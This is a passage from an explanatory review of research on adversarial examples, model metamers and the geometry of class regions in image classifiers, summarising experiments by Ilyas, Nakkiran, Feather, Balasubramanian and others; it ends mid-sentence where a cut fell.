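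*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) argued that label attacks pass on a trained network's rule in a similar way. It was part of a discussion of the Ilyas experiments in the online journal *Distill*. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then kept only the 18,768 training images that it misclassified, unaltered, and labelled them with its wrong predictions. A new network trained on these reached 49.7% test accuracy, although none of its training labels were correct. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing as digits, and a new network trained only on those pictures recognised 91% of real MNIST digits.

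In the feature-matching sets, information about a network's rule could leak through the images rather than the labels. The labels come from the original dataset, not from a network's predictions, but the search uses a network to choose the pixels.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that this kind of transfer is what they had claimed. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass as a frog because frogs often have green backgrounds, and a new network can learn that real association from the mistake. They added that examples consistent with a network's rule are not always enough to recover that rule, and cited a set of attacks by Preetum Nakkiran.

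### Attacks that other networks do not share

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed label attacks that work on only one network. He minimised

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where L is the loss, f is the attacked network, t is the wrong label, y is the true label and the fᵢ are ten other networks trained on the same data. The first term pushes f towards the wrong label, while the second keeps the other ten on the right one. With a limit of 8 levels out of 255 per pixel value, the attack succeeded on f for 98.6% of images, but made a newly trained network give the same wrong label for only 0.8%. For ordinary attacks, this transfer rate was 52.1%.

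Nakkiran then repeated the training experiment in which each class gets the next label. A classifier trained on ordinary attacks under the same pixel limit was right on 23.7% of real test images. One trained on his attacks was right on 2.5% and usually gave the next label instead, as if it had learned what people see in the pictures.

The new classifier could easily have learned from the visible content instead, so this result alone does not refute the idea that it recovers the first network's rule. Crawford and colleagues removed that alternative by assigning labels at random. Their new classifier reached 62.0% accuracy with ordinary attacks but only 11.3% with attacks built on Nakkiran's principle, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The labels in both sets matched the attacked network's predictions, so such a match is not enough for a new network to learn a rule that works on real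 images. The large difference is good evidence that ordinary attacks add patterns that other networks also use.

One could run the same check for feature matching by making an image match the reference's features in one network while keeping other networks' predictions on the starting image's class. Neither Nakkiran nor Crawford and colleagues did this, so the evidence that the non-robust set contains shared patterns is less direct.

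Nakkiran also showed that a network can be oversensitive even when the data contain no brittle patterns. He trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule would withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel value, but a change of 0.01 was enough to flip the network's answer for almost all test images. The network had overfitted to the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues accept that oversensitivity can arise this way and claim only that this is not the whole explanation.

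### Traces that a person might recognise

A constructed image might also contain a faint trace of the reference that people would recognise if it were stronger, and a new classifier could learn the labels from that trace. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested for this in the label-attack sets by using only ten linear features that small perturbations could not overturn. When the attack labels were random, a linear classifier trained on these features was right on 23.5% of CIFAR-10 test images, so robust patterns had leaked into that set. With the fixed relabelling, accuracy was 6.8%, which is below chance, and Goh found no sign of a leak.

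The non-robust set could have the same leak as the random-label set, because its starting images are unrelated to the labels. The leak could be larger, since nothing limits how far the search may change the image. The low robust accuracy of the resulting classifier doesn't rule this out, because a classifier that relies on faint traces has to respond strongly to small changes, so it would be fragile even if the traces were of legs or ears.

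### How much of an attack is shared

Crawford and colleagues developed a measure of whether an attack changes patterns that other networks also use. They train four more networks that differ from the attacked one only in their random starting weights, and average the predicted probabilities. The measure is

JS_Δ = JS(prediction for the original, prediction for the attacked image) / ρ,

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of probabilities and ρ is its average for pairs of ordinary images from the original class and the target class. A value near 0 means that the other networks hardly react to the attack, which the researchers call an *adversarial bug*. A value of 1 means that they react as if the image had been exchanged for one of the target class.

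The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with a value below 0.10.

| Permitted change per pixel value, out of 255 | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | not given |
| 3 | 39.6% | not given |
| 5 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | not given | 24.5% |
| 32 | not given | 3.5% |

Small attacks on the ordinary network thus mostly exploit quirks specific to that network, while larger ones nearly always affect the other networks too. The cut-off of 0.10 is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues describe the two kinds as ends of a continuous range. The five networks also share an architecture and training data, so the measure cannot distinguish a pattern in the photographs from a quirk that this architecture tends to acquire. Other architectures succeeded on the feature-matching sets, so such a quirk is a less likely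 explanation there.

Feature matching usually changes an image more than the smallest attack that changes its label, which suggests that it mostly uses patterns that networks share. But other networks seldom gave Sabour and colleagues' ImageNet feature adversaries the label of the reference image. Matching a specific photograph in a thousand-class network may therefore take more than the patterns that ten-class networks share.

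### What kind of pattern it could be

If brittle patterns occur in natural photographs, they should sometimes mislead a network without any attack. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 2,140 of 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs (4.3%) that an ordinary ResNet-50 got wrong and an adversarially trained one got right. Removing fine detail corrected the ordinary network's label for 31.8% of them, though some improvement was inevitable because that network had been wrong about all of them. When the researchers moved the fine detail to another photograph, the network gave that photograph the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. The patterns' effect therefore depends on the picture they are in, which may be why Ilyas and colleagues' search had to fit the changes to each starting image.

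*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes an explanation partway between attributing attacks to patterns in the data and attributing them to accidents of the weights. A network can represent more patterns than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in a layer, so that each pattern slightly activates others. An attack can then weakly activate many unrelated patterns whose combined interference imitates the target. A new network could learn from such images because each of those patterns is useful on its own. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis showed that more overlap made attacks easier and that adversarial training reduced the overlap. They did not test their account of why new classifiers learn from attacked images.

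Whether a brittle pattern is useful also depends on how the new network is trained. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built feature-matching sets from Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. A network trained with labels on the non-robust set reached 64.5% of the accuracy it would have had with the original images. A network trained by contrastive learning, which uses no labels and teaches the network to represent altered copies of an image similarly, reached only 7.4%. With the robust set, the figures were 88.0% with labels and 77.5% with contrastive learning. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training. But training without labels does little to make a network pick out a faint pattern from everything else in the picture, so the network's failure does not show that the pattern is an accident.

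The robust set also contains brittle patterns. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, the classifier trained on it kept 42.2% accuracy under attacks of 3 levels per pixel value but only 2.0% at 8 levels, where the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Over 90% of the successful attacks at 8 levels had a JS_Δ of at least 0.10, so accidents of one network's weights explain few of them. The researchers then built another set by matching the features of this new classifier. The images in this set again looked like their random starts, much as in the non-robust set. Although the new classifier was trained on images that resemble their references, matching its features did not force an image to resemble its reference.

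## Asking people to recognise images that match a network's features

In most work on matched images, the researchers themselves judged what a constructed image looks like, often from a few printed examples. Feather and colleagues instead paid participants to name the object in such images. They also started every search from random noise, and they call the resulting images *model metamers*. Feature adversaries and swapped images look like their appearance images largely because the construction starts from those images or copies most of their numbers. A search from noise has no appearance image, so if the result looks like a dog, that resemblance must come from matching the network's features.

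### Matching from noise

The search adjusts the pixels to minimise

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where A is the list of numbers that a chosen stage of the network outputs for the reference photograph, and A′ is the list for the image under construction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the starting noise has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so it looks like slightly grainy grey. The search takes 24,000 steps. Each step can have a Euclidean length of at most 1 at first, and this limit halves every 3,000 steps. Unlike Mahendran and Vedaldi, Feather and colleagues did not penalise unnatural images, because such a penalty adds knowledge about photographs that the network itself may lack.

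Where a ReLU outputs zero, its gradient is also zero, so the search can't use it to activate that neuron. Noise leaves many neurons inactive, so Feather and colleagues replaced the gradient of the ReLU at the matched layer with 1 everywhere.

A metamer entered the experiments only if it matched its reference much better than chance and the network gave both the same label. The researchers measured the match with two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio,

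10·log₁₀(Σx² / Σ(x − y)²),

where x runs over the reference's numbers and y over the metamer's. A ratio of 20 decibels, for example, means that the difference between the two lists is a tenth as long as the reference's list. On all three measures, the metamer had to fall outside the distribution for a million random pairs of training images. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so about a thousand of those pairs should show the same class, and merely sharing a class would not be enough to pass. Very few images passed this test but got a different label from their reference.

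### The recognition task

In the classic test for metamers, people try to tell two stimuli apart. That would be too strict a test for a classifier, because people could tell two pictures of a dog apart by the background, which a classifier should ignore. Feather and colleagues therefore tested only whether people would put the metamer in the same class as its reference. Any network that ignores only what people ignore when they recognise objects must pass this test. But passing proves little, because a network that copied its input unchanged would also pass. Its only metamer of a photograph would be the photograph itself.

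The references were 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 300, and then clicked one of 16 icons. Someone guessing at random would be right 6.25% of the time. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, either the original or a metamer from one stage of one network, so nobody could recognise a metamer by remembering its reference.

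Feather and colleagues ran 12 such experiments online, most of them with 20 to 23 people. Of the 417 people who took a short trial round, 341 passed and went on. The analysis includes the 270 who also got at least 15 of 16 easy control trials right. Participants recognised ordinary photographs at least as accurately as in the laboratory, where the researchers had measured 89% accuracy.

### Recognition falls with depth

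The first experiments used ten standard vision networks, five of them trained on larger datasets than the usual version of ImageNet. In all ten, people recognised metamers less well when the matched stage was deeper in the network, and at the latest stages they did little better than guessing. The networks labelled the same metamers as accurately as the original photographs. Many of the late-stage images looked like noise. How closely a metamer matched its reference did not predict whether people recognised it, so poor matches do not explain the result.

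The same happened with sound in two networks trained to recognise speech. Metamers from their late stages sounded like noise, and people could seldom pick out the spoken word from 793 options. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found similarly excessive invariance in networks that process graphs.

Four networks trained without class labels also gave unrecognisable metamers at late stages, although some did better at intermediate ones, so training on labels is not the cause. Reliance on texture does not explain the result either. Training on photographs with altered textures makes networks rely more on shape, but the metamers of two networks trained this way were no more recognisable than those of standard networks.

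The number of dimensions explains part of the decline. An early stage may output more numbers than the image contains, so matching them leaves little freedom to vary the image. Matching 1,000 logits leaves 149,528 directions free, and does not require the search to remove the noise from them. In the earlier example of a network that randomly rotates the space of images, a noise image would still look like noise after 1,000 of its coordinates were replaced with those of a photograph. We would therefore expect noisy metamers at the last stage even from an untrained network.

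### What adversarial training changes

Dimension counting cannot be the whole explanation, because networks of the same size can give very different metamers. Feather and colleagues tested five adversarially trained networks. People recognised metamers from the late stages of these networks significantly better than those from standard networks with the same architecture, though still less well than natural photographs. The 16-way task probably understates the gap between these metamers and natural photographs, because people can often guess the right category from a badly distorted picture.

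Training with random perturbations of equal size did not help, so the improvement depends on choosing the perturbations that most disturb the network.

The researchers also tried to get the same improvement by changing only the search, adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's smoothness penalty to it. The penalty made the metamers of a standard AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, easier to recognise, but not as easy as those of the adversarially trained AlexNet. It also made the match worse. At the first ReLU layer, only 2 of 400 images passed the matching test under the strongest penalty, so the experiments used weaker penalties for early layers.

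A metamer that looks like noise can be explained in the same two ways as a feature adversary. The network may be insensitive to the object, or it may be oversensitive to faint patterns. Oversensitivity alone could explain why adversarial training makes metamers easier to recognise, because the search then has to make larger changes to the image, and these more often look like the object.

If oversensitivity were the only cause, more robust networks should always have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, robustness to attacks correlated with the recognisability of final-stage metamers (ρ = 0.73), but most of this correlation came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not significant. This is weak evidence against a link, because with 25 networks the true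 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6.

A comparison of two modified AlexNets shows that similar robustness to small perturbations does not guarantee similarly recognisable metamers. Networks often shrink their feature maps by keeping only some of the values. Without smoothing beforehand, this can turn fine patterns into false coarse ones, an effect called *aliasing*. LowpassAlexNet smooths first, while VOneAlexNet begins with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex, with noise added to their output during training. The two were about equally robust to attacks on the label, and both were more robust than the standard AlexNet to these attacks and to feature adversaries. Yet people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much better than VOneAlexNet's, mainly at intermediate stages, possibly because aliasing lets fine noise produce the same features as a coarse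 shape.

Recognisability did not correlate significantly with two other common measures of a good vision model: accuracy on unusual images, such as line drawings and silhouettes, and how well a network predicts the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual areas. Four of the first five networks tested had ranked among the top 11 on a benchmark for predicting these responses.

### Invariances that belong to one network

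Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. If a metamer differed from its reference only in ways that any good classifier should ignore, other classifiers should label it correctly. Other networks generally mislabelled late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50. Results were similar for metamers from networks trained without labels, while those from adversarially trained networks were more often labelled correctly. Across 219 stages of the vision networks, the stages whose metamers people recognised were also those whose metamers other networks labelled correctly.

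Many of the invariances that make metamers unrecognisable to people are therefore specific to one network, and neither the task nor the training photographs require them. Feather and colleagues conclude that adversarial training removes some of these invariances rather than adding new ones, because new ones would not have made the metamers transfer better to other networks.

A metamer that other networks mislabel can still contain patterns they could learn to use, so this result need not conflict with that of Ilyas and colleagues. In their work, new classifiers learned patterns from matched images that also worked on ordinary photographs. Those classifiers trained on thousands of matched images and could learn to pick out faint patterns. The networks here had not been trained on metamers, and static may disrupt their classifications even where a useful pattern is present.

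People might have private invariances too. If everyone had some, one person's metamers would look like noise to another, and the results would describe recognition systems in general rather than a difference between networks and people. Feather and colleagues could not test this because their search requires access to the system's internal responses. They argue that private invariances are avoidable, since adversarial training and less aliasing reduced them. But this shows that networks can have fewer private invariances, not how many a person has.

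Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, have since searched for the metamers of individual people. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only to choose 18 directions in which to alter a photograph. Eight participants saw the original and an altered version in random order, then saw one of the two again and said which it was. The alteration shrank after two correct answers in a row and grew after each error, so it approached the largest change that a person could not reliably see. For a given network layer and position in the visual field, the standard deviation of this threshold across people was 10% to 20% of its average.

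People were least sensitive to alterations based on the network's first layer. Kamao and colleagues take this as a sign that the network's early processing matches human vision less well than its later processing. By contrast, the metamers of Feather and colleagues diverge from human recognition at late stages. The two tests measure different things, though, because Kamao and colleagues asked whether small pictures shown away from the centre of gaze looked the same, not whether they showed the same kind of object. They also tested everyone on the same 18 directions, so they could easily have missed an invariance peculiar to one person.

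### Losing a class without gaining another

An unrecognisable metamer no longer looks like its reference's class, but it does not look like another class either. Participants had to click one of 16 icons, with no "none of these" option, so a click on "boat" does not mean that the person saw a boat. To find out whether the errors followed a pattern, Feather and colleagues repeatedly split the participants into two halves and compared which categories each half confused. For late stages, they detected no reliable agreement between the halves, so the participants seem to have been guessing.

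These images therefore belong in Tramèr and colleagues' "garbage class". They show that an image can match the network's features for a dog without containing a recognisable dog, but they don't show that the network would confuse a dog with a cat.

Feather and colleagues also acknowledge that their search may not sample metamers evenly. Uneven sampling could distort comparisons between networks if the search tends to find one network's unrecognisable metamers and another's recognisable ones. It cannot undermine the basic finding, because one unrecognisable metamer is enough to prove that a network is insensitive to a difference that matters to people.

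Nanda and colleagues had already got different results by changing the search objective. Two methods from 2025 changed the search in other ways, and both produced recognisable images from late layers.

### Searching among natural-looking images

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for images without using gradients. An image generator trained on natural pictures turns a list of 4,096 numbers into an image. In each round, an evolutionary algorithm tests 50 lists and uses the best 30% to guide the next round, for up to 500 rounds. The search aims to keep the network's score for one class, such as "cup", close to a reference image's score while pushing the representation at a chosen layer as far as possible from the reference's.

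A late-layer metamer matches its reference at that layer, whereas a late-layer image from this method differs from its reference there as much as possible and matches it only in one class score. These images are not in the layer pre-image, or even the logit pre-image, because the other 999 logits can change.

For the recognition experiment, Tausani and colleagues used 120 photographs from 12 categories and two ResNet-50s, one standard and one adversarially trained. The 25 participants saw each image for 50 milliseconds and chose among the 12 categories. They recognised images from the adversarially trained network better overall, but depth had opposite effects in the two networks. Images from the standard network were easiest to recognise when the search had pushed them away from the reference at a late layer, while those from the adversarially trained network were easiest when it had pushed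 them away in pixel values.

The changes at each depth suggest why late-layer images from the standard network are easier to recognise. Pushing pixel values away from the reference mainly altered brightness and contrast. Doing the same at a middle layer altered texture and colour, and at a late layer it tended to alter the viewpoint or the number of objects. People still recognise a cup when they see it from another side, so they share the invariance to viewpoint.

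Tausani and colleagues also made metamers of the same photographs, using Feather and colleagues' code and settings. They tested whether other networks, rather than people, could recognise these metamers. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the average accuracy of six standard networks, and the second is that of six adversarially trained ones. Guessing would give 8.3%.

| Images | Network they were made for | Pixel values | Middle layer | Late layer |
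|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metamers | Standard | 99.9% / 98.9% | 93.9% / 88.3% | 31.0% / 12.1% |
| Metamers | Adversarially trained | 99.8% / 98.9% | 99.7% / 98.5% | 99.4% / 99.0% |
| Gradient-free images | Standard | 39.7% / 22.4% | 47.6% / 25.6% | 77.9% / 63.6% |
| Gradient-free images | Adversarially trained | 84.3% / 93.6% | 72.2% / 85.7% | 72.1% / 88.8% |

The standard network's late-layer figure rose from 31.0% in the 2023 result to 77.9%, but the generator accounts for at least part of this apparent reversal. It was trained on natural pictures, so it rarely produces static, and Tausani and colleagues note that it strongly favours natural-looking images. Feather and colleagues deliberately avoided this kind of help because they wanted to know whether the network's features alone are enough to make an image recognisable. Images made with the generator can't show this, because the generator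 adds natural structure of its own.

In this comparison, the standard network's metamers also matched their references poorly. At the late layer, their average distance from the reference was 357, almost as large as the average distance of 385 between two photographs of the same category. Such images would probably fail the matching test of Feather and colleagues, so their low recognisability is weak evidence about true metamers. The adversarially trained network's metamers matched closely, with an average distance of 8, compared with 239 between two photographs of the same category. The gradient-free images for the standard network were 858 from their references at the late layer, more than twice the distance between two photographs of the same category.

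The gradient-free images therefore do not overturn the basic conclusion of 2023. They show that a standard network's score for "cup" also stays high across many changes that do not stop people from recognising the cup, which a search starting from noise would be unlikely to reveal. However, they weaken the case for any general ranking of networks by how human their invariances are, because the advantage of adversarial training was greatest at late layers for metamers but shrank with depth for gradient-free images.

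### Matching several networks at once

If unrecognisable metamers come from invariances specific to one network, then metamers that match several networks at once should be recognisable, because they can differ from the reference only in ways to which all the networks are invariant. In the two-pixel example, a network that computes 10·x₁ + x₂ gives 6.4 for both the light reference image (0.55, 0.90) and the dark image (0.63, 0.10). A second network that computes x₂ − 10·x₁ gives −4.6 for the reference but −6.2 for the dark image. Only the reference matches on both networks, because the two features add up to 2·x₂, which determines x₂ and then x₁.

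Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on real networks in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. Their search starts from noise, takes ten steps towards matching one network, then moves on to the next, for 40,000 steps in all. One set combined four convolutional networks (ConvNeXt, AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18). Others combined vision transformers or adversarially trained networks. The researchers matched each network 20%, 50% or 80% of the way through its layers and called these the early, middle and late stages.

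The convolutional sets, with or without adversarial training, produced recognisable metamers even at the late stage. About 25 networks not used in the search classified the late-stage metamers with an average accuracy of 41.9%, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. The standard transformers' metamers looked unnatural and were hard to recognise. The adversarially trained transformers' metamers looked natural to the researchers, but other networks often mislabelled them.

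No human participants judged these images. Feather and colleagues found that networks and people tend to recognise the same metamers, but this may not hold for every kind of image. The natural-looking transformer metamers are one sign of disagreement. Another is that the judging networks' average accuracy was only 47.7% at the early stage, where metamers normally look most like their references. Lukas and colleagues point out that small changes can mislead the judging networks even when a person can clearly identify the picture.

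The late stage here is also earlier than the stages at which people were close to guessing in 2023. Counted in layers, the 80% point of a ResNet-50 is the end of its third group of layers, which outputs 14 × 14 × 1,024 = 200,704 numbers, more than the image contains. Matching several networks there adds more constraints, so the images may be recognisable partly because the search has little freedom left. Matching the logits of four networks would be a stricter test, since it fixes only 4,000 numbers.

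The comparison with single networks is also imperfect because the convolutional network that Lukas and colleagues matched alone, VGG-19, was not in the set of four. One of those four, matched alone, might have given better metamers than VGG-19 did.

A further experiment made metamers for 100 random sets of two to ten networks, matching features at the middle stage. Other networks labelled 75.1% of these metamers correctly on average. Sets that included an adversarially trained Swin transformer scored 11.8 percentage points higher than sets without it. Including a standard ResNet-50 added 0.8 points and including one with random weights added 0.3, both far too small to distinguish from chance variation between sets. These results fit the idea that combining networks removes private invariances, but in mixed sets much of the gain may come from the adversarially trained members.

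## How far the region of unchanged prediction extends

A feature adversary or a metamer is a single image that a network treats like its reference. Finding one does not show how the network labels the images between the two, or how much of image space it would label the same way. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) examines the images in between using an algorithm called *Level Set Traversal*. The algorithm starts at a reference image, such as a goose, and moves in small steps towards an appearance image, such as a terrier, while keeping the network's confidence in "goose" high.

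### Stepping across the gradient

A *level set* contains all the inputs to which a network gives the same probability for a chosen class. To stay close to the reference's level set, the algorithm uses the gradient g of the loss for the reference's class. The loss rises fastest along g, so confidence in that class falls fastest. A small step at right angles to g leaves the confidence almost unchanged. An image with 150,528 pixel values has 150,527 independent directions at right angles to g, so the algorithm can move towards almost any photograph.

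With pixel values between 0 and 1, each of the 400 steps works as follows:

1. Compute the difference Δ between the appearance image and the current image.
2. Remove the part of Δ that lies along g, which leaves Δ − (g·Δ/‖g‖²)·g, and move by 1% of the result.
3. Move each pixel value by up to 0.002 against g, to make up for any lost confidence.
4. Stop if the confidence has fallen more than 0.2 below the reference's.

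The two-pixel network with the feature 10·x₁ + x₂ shows the effect of the projection. The reference image (0.55, 0.90) has a feature of 6.4, and the appearance image (0.50, 0.10) has a feature of 5.1. The difference Δ from the reference image to the appearance image is (−0.05, −0.80), and the feature's gradient is (10, 1). Removing the part of Δ along the gradient leaves about (0.08, −0.79), and adding this to the reference image gives (0.63, 0.11). The feature of this new image is still 6.4, and no other point with that value is closer to the appearance image.

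In this linear example, one full step is enough. In a real network, the gradient varies from point to point, so a step at right angles to it drifts off the level set, which makes the correction against g essential. In a test on 500 photographs, omitting this correction made the final images much less like their appearance images, but a correction a tenth of the usual size worked just as well.

The algorithm constrains only the probability of the reference's class, which can fall by up to 0.2. The other 999 probabilities, the logits and all the hidden features can change. The work's conclusion describes large changes that "leave network activations unchanged", but the method does not ensure this. The final image belongs to the reference's label pre-image, a much weaker match than Sabour and colleagues or Jacobsen and colleagues aimed for.

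### From goose to terrier

Balasubramanian and colleagues took about 1,000 ImageNet photographs as references and paired each with five photographs of other classes, the appearance images. They measured how far each final image was from its appearance image with LPIPS, a distance tuned to human judgements of similarity. They also averaged the confidence in the reference's class along the straight line from the reference to each final image, and over triangles whose corners were the reference and two of its final images. DeiT-S in the table is a small vision transformer.

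| Network | LPIPS to appearance image | Confidence at reference | Mean confidence on straight lines | Mean confidence in triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.057 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.024 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.219 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

An LPIPS of 0.002 means that the final terrier is almost indistinguishable from the original photograph. Stopping after 100 steps gave an average of 0.288. No human participants judged the images, but for the standard ResNet-50 the pixel differences from the appearance image are so small that there is little doubt that they look alike. The root-mean-square difference is about 2 brightness levels out of 255, and the largest difference in a typical image is 12.

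The projection removes very little of each step. If it removed nothing, each step would cover 1% of the remaining distance, and 200 steps would reduce the distance to 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13.4% of its initial value. The measured distance at step 300 was 13.5% of its value at step 100. The algorithm therefore moves almost straight from the goose to the terrier and adds only a faint pattern on the way. With larger steps, which cover more of the distance, the final image differed from the terrier by about one brightness level on average.

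The final image is thus also an ordinary adversarial example for the terrier photograph, and the network's oversensitivity to faint patterns can explain why it labels the image a goose. The original terrier, which the network normally labels correctly, is outside the goose region and about one level from the final image. The goose photograph is roughly 100 levels from the final image. The goose region therefore extends almost to the terrier, but at least one of its boundaries is very close to the final image.

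### Straight lines to a feature adversary

Balasubramanian and colleagues also measured a standard ResNet-50's confidence along the straight line from a reference to a feature adversary, for 1,000 pairs. The median was high at both ends but fell to nearly zero in between. The same happened with attacks that aimed only at the label.

Confidence stays high along the straight line to a traversal's result but not along the line to a feature adversary, even though the adversary matches thousands of hidden features and the traversal's result only has to match one probability. This is probably because the two searches proceed differently. A feature-matching search stays near the terrier photograph and finds a pattern that cancels the terrier's features there. Halfway along the line, the image is a blend of goose and terrier with half of that pattern, and nothing in the search ensures that confidence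 stays high for this combination. Level Set Traversal adjusts its pattern at every stage between the two photographs. It also averages the correction over recent steps, which the researchers say helps keep the straight line inside the region.

The researchers tested only straight lines, which cannot establish their description of standard attacks as disconnected from the reference. The two tips of a horseshoe are connected through its curve, even though the straight line between them leaves the horseshoe. A curved path might similarly connect a feature adversary to its reference.

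### A star with many arms

A set is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. It is *star-like* if it has at least one point from which the straight line to every other point in the set stays inside. A five-pointed star is star-like but not convex, because the line between two neighbouring tips crosses the gap between the arms.

The high confidence on lines from the reference suggests that part of its region is star-like, with the reference at the centre and the lines as arms. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested five arms per reference but suggest there may be as many arms as images of other classes. This is plausible because they chose the appearance images at random and the method worked for nearly any pair.

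The triangles show how much of the space between two arms also belongs to the region. In the standard ResNet-50, the mean confidence over the triangles is 0.56, but confidence between the arms is lower because the mean includes points on the arms. The researchers sampled 66 evenly spaced points per triangle. If these form a grid with 11 points on each side, 21 lie on the two arms, where confidence averages 0.96, and the other 45 must average about 0.37. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the same calculation gives about 0.78.

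The high dimension of the input space makes long straight arms less surprising in a ReLU network. Within each linear polytope of input space, the chosen class's logit has a constant gradient. If a line crosses n polytopes, any direction at right angles to all n gradients leaves that logit unchanged in every one of them. At least 150,528 − n independent directions meet this condition, which is 149,528 for a line that crosses 1,000 polytopes. But if the whole network were linear, the region of high confidence would be convex, so the triangles between the arms would also have high confidence. The low confidence there in the standard network therefore shows that it is far from linear over these distances.

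### Why adversarial training can seem to make things both better and worse

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude from the triangles that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to changes that matter. But people recognise the metamers of adversarially trained networks better than those of standard ones, which suggests that adversarially trained networks are more sensitive to such changes.

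Part of the difference between 0.56 and 0.83 comes from where the traversal ended. The final images of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 were further from their appearance images, and some contained visible traces of the reference. In a typical image, at least one pixel value differed from the appearance image by about 190 levels out of 255. Confidence stays high more easily across triangles whose corners are closer to the reference. In the standard network, mean triangle confidence was 0.91 after 100 steps, 0.70 after 200 and 0.56 after 400. After 200 steps, its images had an LPIPS of 0.064, close to the adversarially trained network's 0.057, so a fairer comparison is 0.70 against 0.83, which is about half the original gap.

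The effect also does not appear in every network. In DeiT-S, adversarial training lowered the triangle figure from 0.68 to 0.59, roughly in line with the lower confidence at the reference. On CIFAR-10, a standard network scored 0.86 and three adversarially trained ones scored between 0.79 and 0.89.

Where adversarial training widens the region, it can also make metamers more recognisable, because an image in the region only has to keep the same prediction, while a metamer has to match the reference's features. Suppose images have two visible properties, a and b, and an adversarially trained network has exactly these two features. If it confidently predicts "goose" whenever a is above 0.5, its goose region includes images with every possible b. But an image that matches both features must have the reference's a and b, so it looks like the reference. An ordinary network might instead compute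 a + 100·m and b + 100·n, where m and n are the strengths of two faint patterns. A search can match both of these features by adjusting only m and n, so the matched image can have any a and b.

Adversarial training weakens the network's response to faint patterns such as m and n, which makes a full match more recognisable. It also rewards confidence that changes slowly as the image changes, so confidence can stay high further from the reference. But the training only covered changes of up to 4 levels per pixel value. The sides of the triangles are far longer than that, so the training objective alone does not guarantee a region that wide.

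### Counting the directions in a region

Arms and triangles are one- and two-dimensional samples of a region in a space with thousands of dimensions. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to estimate the dimension of the whole region. They defined a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class as the set of all images to which the network gives a probability above 0.9 of belonging to that class. To sample it, they drew every pixel value of a starting image uniformly between 0 and 1, then used gradient ascent on the image until the probability passed 0.9.

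Their main measure is the *participation ratio*,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²),

where D is the number of pixel values and the λ's are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions, chosen so that the samples' coordinates are uncorrelated. Variances of 1, 1 and 0 give 2² / 2 = 2, because the samples spread equally in two directions. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 10² / 66 ≈ 1.5, because one direction dominates. The ratio reaches D only when the samples spread equally in every direction.

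| Network | Pixel values | Participation ratio of class regions | Participation ratio of natural photographs of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| CLIP, full-sized images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. It has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues used descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom". They counted an image as part of a description's region if the cosine similarity between their embeddings was at least 0.6. As a control, they used a meaningless string of letters. Its region had practically the same participation ratio as the regions of real descriptions, so the high values do not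 depend on the description being meaningful. Samples from both kinds of region looked like noise.

The threshold of 0.6 is very strict. Natural photographs typically score only about 0.3 against a simple description of their content, and white noise scores about 0.25. The CLIP regions therefore exclude typical photographs of the things described. They show that noise can be made to match a description far better than a photograph does, but they are not the sets of images that CLIP would assign to a description in ordinary use.

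### Does starting from noise inflate the estimate?

Uniform random noise spreads equally in every direction, so its true participation ratio is D. If the search changes each noise image only slightly, the resulting images will have nearly the same ratio, whatever the shape of the region they reach.

The reported values are close to what untouched noise would give. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that a limited number of samples biases the participation ratio downwards. When every pixel is observed and the samples have similar lengths, the bias is approximately

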